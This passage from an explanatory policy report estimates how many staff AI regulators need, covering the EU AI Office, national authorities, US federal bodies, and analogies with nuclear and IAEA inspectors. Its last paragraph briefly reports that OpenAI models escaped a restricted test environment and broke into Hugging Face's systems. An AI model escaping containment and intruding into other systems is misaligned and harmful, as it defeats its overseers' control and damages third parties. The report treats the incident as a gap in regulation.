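| Formal investigations | 3 | 600 | 9 |
| Checking training-data summaries | 30 | 10 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | | | **34.5** |

The total is close to the size of the present safety unit, though lawyers in the other unit would do some of this work. The same list would require 160 people only if the office tested all 20 models and spent about 1,450 person-days on each. A longer list would make Pour Demain's figure easier to justify. The table leaves out following up serious incidents, inventing new tests and defending fines in court, all of which could take many people.

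The number of people a regulator needs also depends on its priorities. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI argues that regulators should concentrate on the few companies developing the most capable models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted by Dagens PS, warns the Commission against spending all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. An office that follows Touzet's advice mainly needs people who can test models. Covering the full range of risks would also require specialists in subjects such as discrimination.

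### National authorities and high-risk systems

National authorities enforce the Act for most other AI systems. Member states had to name these authorities by 2 August 2025, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (Pinto, 2025) reports that some had still not formally done so a week before the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission reported continuing delays and acknowledged that member states had trouble finding specialists. Nobody appears to have published an EU-wide count of the people these authorities employ, so there is no way yet to tell whether the total falls between 27 and 675.

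Much of their work will concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI that controls a safety function in a medical device. Before such a system goes on sale, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Developers can often do this themselves, while outside bodies check many of the products that already needed certification. In 2021 the Commission estimated that verification would cost €3,000 to €7,500 per system. If an assessor costs €1,000 a day, that pays for 3 to 7.5 days of work, and 5,000 systems a year would require 75 to 188 full-time assessors.

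Once a system is on sale, national inspectors check that it complies, which is called market surveillance. Suppose a country has 1,000 high-risk systems, inspects 5% of them a year at 20 person-days each, and receives 200 complaints that take three days each. It needs eight people, or 23 if it inspects 20% of the systems. With 25 people, the Commission's upper limit, it could inspect at most 22%, and a large country may have far more than 1,000 systems.

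The Act creates much more work for the organisations that use high-risk systems than for regulators. These organisations must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In 2021 the Commission estimated that this oversight would cost each organisation €5,000 to €8,000 a year, enough to pay for 0.1 to 0.16 of a full-time job at €50,000 a year. If 100,000 organisations used such systems, oversight would take the equivalent of 10,000 to 16,000 full-time staff, many times the highest estimate for all the national authorities.

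Even that could be too low for organisations that check individual decisions. An employer whose software screens 200,000 applications a year would need about six full-time people to spend three minutes on each. These reviewers would be recruiters, just as doctors might oversee a diagnostic system and loan officers might oversee a credit model. All of them need training in how their system can fail, but very few need to be AI researchers.

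Legislators have delayed the rules for most high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Lawfare points out that the delay doesn't directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The office therefore needed its scarcest specialists first.

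### Federal bodies in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the US government's standards agency. According to NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, it is the AI industry's main government contact for testing and research, and its duties include writing guidelines for measuring AI security and making voluntary agreements with companies. It also leads a task force that borrows experts from other agencies, including the defence and energy departments and the National Security Agency (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*).

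No official headcount for CAISI appears to be public, but its budget gives a rough upper limit on its staff. *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*, a company blog post (Almeida, 2026), puts the centre's 2026 allocation at $10 million. Jay Obernolte, a member of Congress who wants to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. At an assumed $250,000 per person, including overheads, $10 million would pay for at most 40 people and $100 million for at most 400. Computing would take part of either budget, leaving less for staff.

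The centre has had difficulties with leadership as well as money. Morris reports in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* that its director, Chris Fall, resigned three months after his appointment and that the head of NIST took over temporarily.

The White House also began to review new models in 2026. In June it told OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6, and officials approved early customers one by one. According to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, two White House offices, which handle cybersecurity and science policy, reportedly made the decision without defined standards for what makes a model safe to release. The government has published no staffing figure for these reviews, and a planner can't work one out without standards. Reviewing 20 models a year would require one person at 10 person-days per model and 40 people at 400.

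In October President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. The four officials he named to it also run or help run other parts of government, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*. At its first meeting it commissioned an assessment of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models. It also asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to set up a system for reporting incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

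The force's staff numbers don't seem to be public. A committee that coordinates other agencies could manage with a small secretariat, but an incident-reporting system needs people to read the reports and investigate the serious ones.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulation is a model for stationing government inspectors at AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long kept at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. With about 54 plants in operation, that requires at least 108 inspectors. Two inspectors at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would total only 12.

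But resident inspectors depend on colleagues elsewhere. The NRC has had between 2,500 and 3,000 staff in recent years, or about 25 for every resident inspector if each plant has the minimum of two. At that ratio, 12 resident AI inspectors would belong to an agency of about 300 people. That estimate is probably too high, since many NRC staff do unrelated work, such as licensing new reactors and regulating the medical use of radioactive materials.

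The comparison with nuclear regulation is also weak because a nuclear plant stays in one place and changes slowly. Its licence sets technical limits, so an inspector can read an instrument and know whether the operator has broken a rule. AI developers release new models every few months, and nobody has agreed on equivalent limits for them. An inspector at an AI company would need access to code, computer logs and internal messages, and enough skill to recognise a problem that no rule describes.

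### Inspectors for an international agreement

Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. According to Uuk, 20 other countries have signed it and the EU supports it, but the United States opposes international regulation of AI. People often compare such a body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

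The IAEA has roughly 300 inspectors, who together spend about 14,000 days a year in the field and cover some 1,300 facilities and other locations. Each inspector therefore averages about 47 days a year in the field and spends the rest of their time on preparation, analysis, reports and training.

The number of staff an AI treaty would need depends partly on how many days a year each inspector spends in the field. Suppose an agreement covered 100 large data centres, and two inspectors visited each one four times a year for five days. The visits would take 4,000 person-days a year. That would require 20 inspectors if each spent 200 days in the field, but 85 at the IAEA's rate of about 47 days. The IAEA also employs many other people to analyse samples and satellite images.

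Nuclear material is easier to measure than AI, however. Inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium, and they know roughly how much a bomb requires. AI inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but they could not tell from the count what the chips were computing. A trained model is a file that someone can copy to another country, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train the next one. The United States and China, which lead in AI, are also nuclear-armed states that open only selected civilian facilities to the IAEA, and they have never accepted the kind of inspection that an AI treaty would require.

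### Whether supervisors need to match the companies

Glass.ai counted 373 safety staff at four AI laboratories, nine or ten times as many as in the AI Office's safety unit. This is a serious shortage if supervisors should match the companies' numbers. The companies know more about their models, can pay more and can have their staff work on a dispute for months. Officials who don't understand a company's evidence may have to accept its conclusions. Dagens PS says that supervising the most powerful models will probably take over 150 people, still fewer than half of the 373.

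Equal numbers are hard to justify, though. Company staff have to build and explain safeguards, while officials only have to judge whether those safeguards are good enough. The law can also make companies do much of the work. When the AI Office asked more than 30 companies about their training data, each had to prepare its own answer. The Commission can fine a company for incorrect or misleading information, according to Mondaq. The threat of a fine works only if someone at the office can recognise a misleading answer, and that takes technical knowledge when the answer is about safety tests.

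Liability could reduce the need for inspectors by giving companies a financial reason to be careful. This works only if injured people can prove that a model caused the harm and the company can pay for it, and no company could pay for the worst disasters that safety researchers worry about. AI liability is also undeveloped in the EU. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complains that it has been neglected since the present Commission took office.

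Outside auditors could replace more of the staff. Google, for example, has called for audits of the most advanced models under government supervision, according to Hashim. In the work plan above, independent tests take 20 of the 34.5 staff. If auditors did the ten tests and officials spent 40 days checking each report, the tests would take two officials and the total would fall to 16.5. If officials also repeated two of the tests to check the auditors' work, the total would be 20.5. The public authority would then need 14 fewer people, but the economy as a whole would not, because the auditors would still need people to run the tests.

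Verdict reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts also supports the AI Office and national authorities. Assuming each member gave ten days a year, the panel would add the equivalent of three full-time people. They would be useful for difficult technical questions but could not replace permanent staff who follow the same companies from one model to the next.

Some regulatory failures have little to do with staff numbers. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Uuk notes that the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. This left it unclear whether the AI Office could act, and a unit of 160 people would have faced the same doubt.
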